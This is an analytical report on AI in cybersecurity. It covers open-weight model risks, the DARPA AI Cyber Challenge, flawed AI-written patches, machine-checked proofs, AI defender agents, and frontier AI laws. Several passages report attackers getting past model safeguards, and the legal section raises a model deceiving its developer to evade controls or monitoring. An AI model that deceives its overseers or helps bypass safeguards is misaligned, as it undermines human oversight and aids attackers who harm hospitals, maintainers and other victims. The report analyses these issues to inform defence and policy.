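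Attackers also have an easier option in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which anyone can download and which scored higher on Moonshot's test. Filtering by one company therefore protects very little while its competitors do nothing similar. It would protect much more if all the leading open-weight developers did it. Moonshot has made that slightly more likely by showing that a model can lose some hacking skill and remain competitive. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5.

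### Whether developers should keep publishing weights

The case for restricting open-weight releases begins with their permanence. Developers have to judge a model's safety correctly before release, and tests are poor at providing that assurance. Zhang cites the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

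The safeguards that come with the download have also been weak. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 465* that most AI policy assumes a few companies control access to the best models. He expects models such as K3 to make that assumption false, but also to start a boom in new businesses.

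Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) cites Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, who considers preventing a concentration of power the clearest argument for open models. A foreign hospital that can't get into Anthropic's vetting programme would probably agree. Z.ai argued that a world with open attack surfaces also needs "an open shield", and it offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. The Hugging Face case supports this argument.

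Supporters can also point to the lack of disasters. Blanco reports that, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by October 6, more than a month after the release of its weights. This is evidence against predictions of immediate catastrophe, but criminals may just need time to learn. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quoted an analyst who thought attackers' skill with AI had not caught up with their ambitions and found much AI-written malware mediocre.

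But one month is a short time, and attacks that use open-weight models are unusually hard to attribute. Anthropic discovered its espionage case because the attackers' requests passed through its own computers. When someone runs GLM-5.3 on a rented server, no model developer has a record of the requests, and investigators may learn which model was involved only if the attacker leaves the server open. The absence of known cases is therefore weaker evidence that an open-weight model hasn't been misused than it would be for a closed one.

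Much of the disagreement is about marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people can already do. By that standard K3.1 Pro looks almost harmless, because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was already available and scored higher on the same test. But every developer can make this argument by pointing to the previous release. Each step is small, yet Moonshot's models went from 33% to 81% in about three months. A fairer comparison would include what happens if all the leading developers follow the same policy.

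The most important models here are Chinese, so a ban on publishing weights in the United States alone would leave attackers with nearly the same choice of models and American defenders with fewer alternatives. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the United States to develop more open models, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei favours more caution. Both have money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic sells access to a closed one.

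Delaying publication seems more promising than either a ban or immediate release. A developer could give a new model to software makers and security teams first and publish the weights later, which would keep nearly all the benefits of openness. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, but its two-week delay was far too short, given that maintainers normally get 90 days to fix a reported flaw. Three or four months would give them time to fix at least the worst flaws. A delay that long would also hurt the developer commercially, because a rival might well have published something better by then.

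## AI on the defending side: finding, fixing and responding

Now that attackers can download models about as capable as Mythos Preview, a lot depends on how well defenders use AI. The largest public trial of automatic repair was the AI Cyber Challenge, run from 2023 to 2025 by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Teams had to build systems that could find and patch flaws in open-source software without human help.

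### The AI Cyber Challenge

Forty-two teams entered the competition, and seven reached the final in August 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses the finalists' code and the competition's records. The organisers planted 63 flaws in 24 real open-source projects. Most were new, so that models couldn't recall the answers from training data. The teams' systems ran unattended for about 143 hours, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

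Most finalists combined language models with fuzzers, the tools that crash programs with random input. A typical system worked like this:

1. A fuzzer ran the program again and again, while a language model wrote scripts that produced better starting inputs.
2. Other agents read the code, picked out suspicious places and tried to build an input that would trigger a flaw there.
3. Once an input caused a crash, a model looked for the cause and wrote a patch.
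4. The system rebuilt the program, tried the same input again and usually ran the project's own tests. If something failed, the model got the error report and tried again.

To see what the language models added, Zhang and colleagues later ran ordinary fuzzing alone. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in programs written in C, but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, which often needed carefully structured input such as a valid spreadsheet. The finalists found 22 flaws that fuzzing had missed. For 15 of them, the system had been told which lines of code had just changed. Developers always know which lines they changed, so they can use such a system to check each change before release.

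The organisers scored submissions by how much of a developer's time they would save or waste.

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that triggers a flaw | 1 to 2 |
| A patch that fixes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| A verdict on whether a given bug report is real | 0.5 to 1 |
| A report linking the findings about one flaw | −7 to 7 |

Late submissions earned as little as half the points for most of these. The organisers also reduced a team's score on a task if many of its submissions were wrong. The published reductions fit a multiplier of

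1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

where *r* is the share of correct submissions. A team that was right half the time lost about 6%, and one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%. Guessing was therefore cheap until most of the guesses were wrong. Theori, a company that submitted many bad patches, lost 16.3 points and with them second place, which paid $1.5 million more than third.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the competing systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%) in the final. In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. Teams took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch and spent about $152 per task. The cost per task differs from the cost per repaired flaw because some tasks contained several planted flaws and others none.

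The ranking reflects the systems' reliability more than their skill. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, and the security company Trail of Bits came second with 219.4. Trail of Bits and Theori were both competitive early on but then almost stopped scoring, probably because one project filled their disks with about a terabyte of files. Zhang and colleagues concluded that standard techniques, run reliably, would have been enough to finish in the top three.

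### Patches that pass every test and are still wrong

The finalists also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first announced 18, while Zhang and colleagues counted 25 and reported that the systems had patched 12 of them. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that outside engineers eventually reproduced 27 issues. Some of these were not security problems. The Apache POI project, for instance, warns users to expect errors when its software processes documents, so it doesn't treat such errors as vulnerabilities. Other projects had already fixed the flaws by the time the engineers got to them.

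A more serious problem is that automatic checks accept many bad patches. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two simpler repair agents and had experts read every patch that passed the checks. The experts rejected 20 of 53 patches from Claude Code and 26 of 57 from the other agent. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Others stopped an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds without fixing the cause.

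The two top teams did better, but 16% and 21% of their patches were still wrong. These results come from models available in 2025, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) reports that a later review of 630 AI-generated patches still found 20% to 40% of them wrong, even though they had passed every automatic check.

A bad patch can be worse than none because maintainers close the report and stop looking, while the patch still shows attackers where the weakness is. Running several repair systems and choosing the patch most likely to be correct helps, according to Diecks, but someone still has to read the chosen patch.

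All seven finalists agreed to publish their systems. Trail of Bits made a version of its system that runs on an ordinary laptop (*Buttercup is now open-source!*, 2025). Many of the others were hard to reuse because they depended on the competition's infrastructure. OSS-CRS is a framework meant to let such systems run elsewhere, and the Open Source Security Foundation adopted it in April 2026.

The systems have kept finding flaws. Woeste reports that one of them, FuzzingBrain, found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, and that maintainers had patched 36 (58%). By comparison, maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported by November. The two sets of flaws may differ in difficulty and age, but maintainers evidently handle dozens of reports much better than thousands.

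### What false reports cost maintainers

Woeste contrasts the competition's checked findings with the "low-quality reports plaguing open source maintainers today". A maintainer may need an hour to disprove a false report that a model can write in seconds.

Suppose a volunteer has five hours a week and needs one hour to check a report and four more to fix a real flaw. If every report is real, the volunteer fixes one flaw a week. If only one in six is real, each fix takes six hours of checking and four of repair, so the volunteer fixes one flaw every two weeks. The false reports halve the rate of repair at no loss to the person who sent them.

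The competition dealt with this by deducting points for false claims. Outside the competition, the best protection is to require an input that reproduces the problem, since a maintainer can run that in minutes. Reproducing a problem doesn't show that it matters for security, though, as the Apache POI case illustrates. Woeste suggests having the systems read a project's documentation before they report anything, which seems an easy improvement.

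Someone has to do the remaining checks. The security firm Ada Logics did them for the competition's findings, so maintainers received only confirmed bugs.

### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

Testing a patch only shows that it works on the inputs somebody tried. Formal verification mathematically proves that a program has a certain property for every input in a defined range. It used to take far too much work for most software. Proving the correctness of seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

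Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a much cheaper approach, developed with Theorem. Claude wrote proofs for 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. The team took the projects' existing fuzz tests and turned each one into a precise statement that the program would finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, whatever the input. Claude then tried to prove the statement.

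EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports a 64 MB limit on inputs. The number of different inputs up to that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. A proof can cover them because each step can apply to a whole class of inputs at once.

Rocq, a program that checks proofs, verified every step. Claude makes mistakes, and a plausible one in a bug report can fool the reader, but a wrong step in a formal proof fails the check. The proofs were too long for anyone to review by hand. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), they run to about 180 million lines, with roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction.

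Attempting a proof was useful even where the proof first failed. Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One of the bugs was a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

The guarantee is narrower than "this library is secure", for several reasons:

- The proofs cover 239 test entry points, and a real program may use the same library in other ways.
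- They apply to code compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor that few ordinary computers use, and to a simplified model of Linux. The same library compiled for a normal laptop needs its own proof.
- A program can run without crashing and still do the wrong thing, such as accepting an expired password.
- A proof applies to one version of the code, so a later update can bring back an error unless someone proves the new version too.

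Claude also proved that zlib, the compression code in the Linux kernel, follows its published specification. This kind of proof is stronger because it covers what the program does as well as whether it crashes. But somebody first has to write down exactly what the program should do, and most software has no such description.

Verification can remove a whole class of flaws from important code, but even complete proofs wouldn't stop an attacker who logs in with a stolen password, as the ransomware affiliates often did.

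### AI defenders against an AI attacker

The simulated networks that AISI uses have no one to respond to an attack. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when AI agents defend a network. They sent an attacking agent into several undefended networks, then repeated some of the attacks with defending agents present. Most attacks used Claude Opus 4.6. The defenders used the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own computers.

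Without defenders, the attacker achieved 41% to 100% of its possible goals, depending on the network. It did worst on eight test networks, where it captured 67 of 164 hidden flags. Its 100% results include full control of two professional training networks built for companies and armed forces. With AI defenders, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues put its success at 0% to 55%. In the 55% case, it captured 6 machines, compared with 11 when the same network had no defender.

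That range leaves out the weaker defences, which the table includes.

| Network | Defence | Attacker's result without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test network, 6 machines | One agent controlling every machine | 6 flags | 0 flags |
| Test network, 6 machines | One agent on one machine | 6 flags | 4 flags |
| Test network, 30 machines | One agent controlling every machine | 20 flags | 0 flags |
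| Test network, 30 machines | One agent on one machine | 20 flags | 18 to 21 flags |
| Company network | Team of Opus 4.6 agents | 11 machines | 6 machines |
| Company network | Team of alias2-mini agents | 11 machines | 11 machines |
| Two linked organisations | Team of Opus 4.6 agents | 16 machines | 0 machines |
| Two linked organisations | Team of alias2-mini agents | 16 machines | 0 machines |

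An agent on a single machine achieved little because the attacker went around it. One agent with control of the whole network stopped the attack completely on both test networks, at a cost of $1.31 to $6.41 per run. A small organisation could afford that, but it would have to trust the agent with every administrator password.

One oversight let the attacker take over the company network despite an otherwise good defence. The Opus 4.6 defender changed the passwords of every account in the central directory but left the factory password on the system that monitored the network. The attacker logged in there and found the defender's commands in the logs, including a new administrator password. The attacker still needed 12 hours to take control, instead of 4. On the undefended network, default and reused passwords had been enough for it to take control without exploiting any software vulnerabilities.

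Detecting an attack quickly doesn't help much if the defender then responds badly. On the same network, alias2-mini noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, while Opus 4.6 took about two hours. But alias2-mini changed no important passwords, and in the fourth hour it locked itself out of its own machine.

Several features of the experiment favoured the defenders. They had a map of the network and its administrator passwords, as real defenders would, but on the professional networks they also had a 30-minute head start. On the 30-machine network, they kept the attacker out with firewall rules that made every server unreachable. This would have taken a company's website offline, but it got full marks because the score counted only captured flags.

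The result for the two linked organisations also overstates how well the defence worked. The attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take the undefended machines, and took only 3 in the first session of about four hours. The defended runs ended after about seven and five hours because the attacker had stopped making progress. Existing strong passwords probably did more than alias2-mini to stop the attacker. Each defending model also had only one run on each professional network, so chance could explain a good part of the differences.

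Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that better models will strengthen both attackers and defenders, so networks with AI defenders will remain a useful test. That depends on whether defenders have models as good as the attackers' and whether providers' filters allow defenders to use them during an attack.

### Whom the advantages favour

An attacker needs only one way in. If a company has 200 places where an intruder could enter, and each is independently secure 99% of the time, the chance that all are secure at a given moment is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

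But the attacker then has to complete several more steps without getting caught. If a successful attack takes five steps and the company has a 20% chance of noticing each, the attacker gets through unnoticed about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If AI monitoring raises the chance to 40% per step, that falls to about 8%. So better detection can make up for many weak entry points, if somebody acts on the alarm before the last step.

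Software makers can also test their code before release and protect every user with one fix, while an attacker has to break into each victim's systems separately.

Mistakes matter less to attackers, though. A failed attack may cost a few dollars, but a failed repair can stop a hospital's equipment. Attackers can also use a new model on the day they get it, while defenders have to find the flaw, write the patch, test it and persuade people to install it. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, expect cost to favour attackers in the short term, even if the technology eventually gives more people access to good defence. The backlog of unpatched flaws supports their short-term forecast, but wider access to good defence depends on how fast organisations learn to update.

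### Organisations that update slowly

AI could make well-run organisations safer and slow ones less safe. After a patch for a flaw is released, an organisation is exposed from the day attackers can exploit the flaw until the day it installs the patch.

In a hypothetical year without AI, software makers publish 10 patches for serious flaws, and attackers need 45 days to turn each into an exploit. With AI, defenders find more flaws, so there are 20 patches, but attackers need only 2 days for each. The table gives the total days of exposure across all the flaws.

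| | Organisation that patches in 3 days | Organisation that patches in 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0 | 150 |
| With AI | 20 | 1,160 |

The fast organisation accepts 20 days of exposure in return for removing ten flaws that somebody might otherwise have used as zero-days, which is probably a good trade. The slow one gets the same ten repairs much later, and its exposure to known flaws rises almost eightfold, so finding more flaws can hurt it.

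Slow organisations also used to be safer because few skilled attackers were interested in them. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that agents remove this protection, and the $25 attacks on online shops suggest they are right.

Such organisations should patch faster, but often they can't. A water company may have no security staff, or may run equipment that it can restart only once a year. It could disconnect the equipment from the internet, or buy software that the supplier runs and updates for all its customers. Both options require less skill than rapid patching, although the second makes many customers depend on one supplier's security.

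### Whether defenders need attacking agents

Zhuo and colleagues go further and argue that defenders must build AI agents that can attack, since safeguards won't stop every attacker. An agent that tries to exploit flaws can predict which ones attackers will use, which a tool that only lists possible flaws can't do. Zhuo and colleagues propose better tests of the whole attack process, agents trained specifically to find and exploit flaws, and strict rules that keep these agents inside audited cyber ranges. Developers would then use what the agents learn to train models that can only defend.

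Trying to exploit a flaw is a good way to find out how dangerous it is, which is why companies have long paid people to attack their systems. There is some evidence that AI also needs to try exploiting flaws to judge them accurately. Mythos Preview, for instance, often rated flaws as more serious than reviewers did. Maintainers with thousands of reports badly need to know which flaws to fix first.

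Many defensive jobs require much less than taking over a computer. The systems in the AI Cyber Challenge patched 43 planted flaws, and for most of these, an input that triggered the flaw was enough.

Happe and colleagues are more worried about the agents themselves. Older attack tools do a limited set of things and require a trained user. An agent's actions and their effects are harder to predict, and people with little skill can use one. Requiring a person to approve each step prevents accidents but doesn't stop a criminal, who will simply approve. They suggest that researchers test the most dangerous agents only in isolated environments and not publish them.

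Both sides therefore rely on isolation. The Hugging Face intrusion, which came five months after Zhuo and colleagues published their proposal, is a strong reason to doubt that isolation is reliable. It is also doubtful that a model can be purely defensive, since one that can find and explain a flaw has already done much of an attacker's work. A few well-secured teams probably should build attacking agents, because otherwise they will be guessing what criminals can do. But most companies would benefit more from changing their default passwords, so this doesn't justify giving such agents to every company with a security budget.

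### What governments and companies have asked for

On June 22, 2026, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, warned that frontier models would change both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," their leaders wrote in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They asked organisations to do five things:

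1. Limit access to systems, and disconnect those that don't need to be online.
2. Install patches faster, especially on operational systems with long update cycles.
3. Deal with old systems that no longer receive support.
4. Restrict who can reach critical systems, and require strong logins.
5. Practise responding to a break-in, on the assumption that one will happen.

They also recommended using AI for defence, but admitted that none of the five actions was new. The advice is sensible given how the ransomware affiliates got in.

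On August 27, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies published an open letter with a similar warning, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported. TechInformed later counted more than 150 signatories, including major banks and Hugging Face.

OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* asks every organisation to treat security as an emergency that comes before everything except critical business operations. It asks them to fix their most dangerous weaknesses first, check that the fixes work, and find another way to protect any system they can't patch without disrupting an essential service. The signatories recommend cheaper models for broad searches and frontier models for the hardest problems.

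They ask security companies to give hands-on help to operators of critical infrastructure, and governments to pay for defence where essential services lack staff or money. They also ask AI companies to provide access to models, funding and training, and to make their agents' actions traceable. These requests go further than the Five Eyes statement because they account for the fact that a small hospital can't follow good advice without people to carry it out.

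But the letter contains no deadlines or amounts of money, and signing it does not commit a company to anything specific. Many signatories also sell the AI and security products it recommends. OpenAI's separate promise of $1 billion in support for defenders is easier to check.

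## Frontier AI laws: whom they bind and how they can still affect criminals

Developers of frontier models also have legal duties. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that most AI risk management was still voluntary, but that a few jurisdictions had begun to require parts of it by law. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now have such rules, which cover cyberattacks along with other dangers.

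### Which companies and attacks the state laws cover

California passed its law, SB 53, in September 2025. It followed SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor had vetoed a year earlier, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use nearly the same definitions.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or individual calculations. A "large frontier developer" is a company that builds such models and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Large developers have most of the duties. Smaller ones mainly have to publish basic facts about each model, report critical incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risks. In all three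 states, only large developers can be fined for breaking these duties.

The threshold measures computing power, which is an imperfect guide to hacking ability. Z.ai more than doubled its model's results on exploitation tests without training a new base model, so a company could presumably build a dangerous model below the threshold. California's legislators anticipated part of this problem and wrote into the law that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, might one day need further legislation. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions.

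The laws also define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

Few of the known attacks that used AI agents would meet that definition. The Aur0ra operators set goals for their agents and corrected them, and the spies Anthropic caught in 2025 approved several key steps. A court might well call that meaningful supervision, which would exclude both cases however much damage they did. The attacks on online shops ran almost unattended, but they surely caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

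The Hugging Face intrusion also did too little damage to qualify. OpenAI might still have had to report it on another ground, because a critical safety incident can include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and lawyers could argue about each condition.

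So the state laws require little specifically against ordinary ransomware, even when a frontier model does most of the attacker's work. Developers still largely decide for themselves whether and how to guard against it.

### What large developers must do

The state laws give large developers four main duties on catastrophic risk:

- **Framework:** They must publish and follow a document that explains how they set capability thresholds, apply safeguards, use outside testers and protect unreleased weights from theft.
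- **Release report:** By the time they release a model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and explain how far outside evaluators were involved.
- **Internal use:** They must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using models inside the company, normally every three months.
- **Incidents:** They must report critical safety incidents by a fixed deadline.

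None of the three laws sets a capability threshold or prescribes a particular hacking test. The company writes its own framework, but the state can fine it for not following it. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal obligation and gives the company a reason to promise less. A company that materially weakens its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This requirement could apply to OpenAI's rewrite of its safety thresholds if those thresholds are part of the framework it publishes under the law.

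New York's law covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). California's law has no such express limit and may reach companies elsewhere, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York requires large developers to register their owners and contacts and to pay for the office that supervises them. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final version dropped plans for outside audits and whistleblower protection.

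The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, checks whether the developer followed its framework and the law's other transparency rules, and examines its internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

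The auditor doesn't have to test how well the model can hack. The audit could still have been useful in a case like GPT-6 Astra's, because an outsider would have had to record whether OpenAI followed its framework.

### The EU's wider definition

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

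A voluntary code of practice explains how a provider can fulfil these duties. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General Purpose AI Code*, cyberattacks are one of four systemic risks that every signatory must consider. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) describes this risk as "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks". This definition could cover an operation like the 2025 espionage campaign, because a model can enable an attack that people direct. The American definition probably leaves out such an operation.

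*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a provider should assess a model's risks. During development, the provider runs small automated tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of training. Before release, it does a full assessment and compares the result with its own criteria for acceptable risk. If the risk is too high, it has to add safeguards and assess the model again. It also has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far, which could give the authorities some warning.

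Signatories must also review their frameworks after a serious incident or near miss suggests that one of their models may be unacceptably risky, even if the incident involved a similar model from another company. The Hugging Face intrusion would therefore give other developers a reason to check their own test environments. The American laws do not require a comparable review.

The EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, gets the unredacted framework. A company can comply in another way, but the European Commission promises in its *General FAQ* that enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the code.

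### Deadlines and fines

The rules take effect at different times. The EU dates below come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) and AICEP's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, and the EU's reporting deadlines come from BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

| | In force | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum fine |
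|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since January 1, 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU, AI Act and code | Since August 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026 for new models and a year later for existing ones | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

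All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger to life.

California's law is therefore the only one of the state laws in force in early December 2026. Its maximum fine is $1 million, less than 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that could face it. The EU's maximum fine for a company with $10 billion in revenue would be $300 million. American developers probably worry more about bad publicity and lawsuits than about state fines.

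*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork of state rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) instead calls the three laws a de facto national standard, since developers will offer their models in all three states. The second description seems more accurate for cyber risk, because the laws' definitions are almost identical and, where the laws differ, a company can usually comply with all three by following the strictest version.

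### Why these laws don't deter attackers

A sceptic can make a simple argument against relying on such laws:

1. The laws impose duties on companies that a government can identify and fine.
2. Ransomware gangs and foreign intelligence services aren't such companies.
3. Attackers already break criminal laws that carry prison sentences, often from countries where nobody will arrest them.
4. Someone who ignores the threat of prison won't change plans because an AI company has to publish a safety framework.

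It follows that the laws don't deter attackers. This is correct, and developers who present their frameworks as protection against criminals should admit it.

Frontier AI laws can still affect attackers who ignore them. Rules on the sale of explosives bind the companies that supply quarries. They make bombings harder, even though bombers ignore them, because a supplier that checks its customers may refuse to sell. AI laws can similarly affect the supply of hacking ability, even if they don't change what anyone wants to do with it. How well this works depends on what alternatives attackers can get.

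**Refusal and detection.** A developer with a legal duty to assess misuse and apply safeguards may refuse an attacker's requests, or notice the attacker and close the account, as Anthropic did with 832 accounts. These measures fail if the attacker hides the purpose of the work or has another model that is nearly as good. They may also backfire, because the provider can no longer see an attacker who switches to a downloaded model.

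If a developer tests a model before release and protects its weights from theft, attackers may have to wait until somebody publishes an equivalent. Open-weight models have recently trailed frontier models by four to seven months. The duty to protect unreleased weights matters because one stolen copy would end the delay immediately. The delay would also end if another company published an equally capable model, which none of the three state laws forbids. Even a long delay does little good if defenders don't install patches in the meantime.

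**Information.** Defenders can use test results and incident reports to learn what attackers will soon be able to do. This fails if the information arrives too late, stays confidential or reaches people who can't act on it.

The state laws are particularly weak on the last of these. All three states exempt incident reports from public records rules, which is sensible for details that would help an attacker. Officials may share the reports with other parts of government but publish only anonymised totals once a year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. None of the laws specifically requires a developer to warn the victim or to share indicators of compromise with other companies. Anthropic did both voluntarily in several of its cases.

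Shorter deadlines would not have helped Hugging Face either. OpenAI announced its role a day after discovering it, sooner than any of the laws would have required, but by then the attack had been over for a week. A reporting deadline that starts only when the company discovers an incident does little to prevent such a delay. In New York and Illinois, the deadline starts somewhat earlier, when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which makes it harder for staff who see a warning to ignore it.

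### When a restriction stops being worthwhile

Restricting a model also hinders defenders. A rough estimate of the net benefit is

*d* × (1 − *q*) × *H* − *C*

*H* is the harm that attackers would cause in a year if all of them could use the restricted model. *d* is the share of attackers whom the restriction keeps from using it. *q* is the share of that harm they could still cause with their best substitute. *C* is the harm from blocking defenders.

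Suppose that *H* is $1 billion, all attackers are equally dangerous, the restriction keeps away 60% of them, and blocked defensive work causes $90 million in harm. The net benefit then depends on the substitute.

| Quality of the substitute | Harm prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $600 million | $510 million |
| 50% | $300 million | $210 million |
| 75% | $150 million | $60 million |
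| 85% | $90 million | $0 |
| 95% | $30 million | −$60 million |
| 100% | $0 | −$90 million |

The benefit disappears when the substitute reaches

1 − *C*/(*d* × *H*) = 1 − 90/600 = 85%

Trusted access can raise this point. If vetted defenders get the model quickly and *C* falls to $30 million, the restriction remains worthwhile until the substitute reaches 95%. If the safeguards keep away only 30% of attackers, the restriction stops being worthwhile at 70%.

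Substitutes also improve with time. Suppose the best one starts at 50% and gains ten percentage points a month, catching up after five months. The restriction then does more good than harm for the first three and a half months, producing a total gain of about $31 million. If the developer never loosens it, the harm to defenders cancels out that gain a little more than eight months after release.

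A developer should therefore regularly compare what its filters block with what downloadable models can do, judging each ability separately. Downloadable models have been able to write phishing emails for years, so refusing to write them does little to stop a determined criminal. Kimi K3.1 Pro is now close to a full substitute for Claude Mythos 5, at least for an attacker who can afford to run it. AISI's results do not show any open-weight model matching GPT-6 Astra's ability to take over a well-secured network, so restricting that ability probably still makes sense.

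The estimate leaves out some benefits. If defenders use a delay to repair flaws, those repairs continue to protect people after the substitute arrives. The estimate also uses average harm, but a small difference in ability could matter a great deal if it lets one attacker shut down a power grid. It leaves out a drawback too, which is what investigators lose when attackers leave a monitored service. Even so, it shows why a safeguard that is sensible in April can be mostly a nuisance by December.

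### Computer crime law

Computer crime laws, such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in the United States and the Computer Misuse Act in the UK, apply to attackers directly. They also let police seize servers and arrest suspects who travel. They are hard to enforce across borders, however. Russia, for instance, does not extradite its own citizens.

Harsher sentences would do little to deter hackers who are rarely caught. Suppose a hacker expects to earn $50,000 from an attack, has a one in 1,000 chance of going to prison and would pay $5 million to avoid it. The expected punishment is equivalent to losing $5,000, a tenth of the gain. A sentence the hacker fears twice as much raises that to only $10,000, so the attack is still worthwhile. Catching enough hackers to raise the chance of prison to one in 50 would bring the expected punishment to $100,000, twice the gain.

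Better cooperation between police forces therefore helps more than new offences. It can't do much about government spies, and it takes time even against ordinary criminals. AI laws could help slightly if they required developers to keep records that police could use.

### Export controls on chips and models

Like AI laws, export controls regulate suppliers, but they are meant to keep a technology out of particular countries. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the United States extended these controls from chips to models. The country began tightening controls on exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. In January 2025, it added the weights of closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the new administration cancelled that rule in May before its main obligations took effect.

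Chip controls could lengthen the preparation time by making it harder for Chinese companies to train new models. Chinese open-weight models have stayed within months of the best American ones despite the controls, though nobody knows how large the gap would have been without them. The controls do almost nothing once a company has published a model, because an attacker needs far less computing power to run it than the developer needed to train it.

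On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department applied export controls to a running service, ordering Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. It did so reportedly because someone had got around the safeguards and reached the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Two weeks later, the government exempted some trusted partners from the rule on Mythos. International access to Fable returned on July 1 with tighter safeguards.

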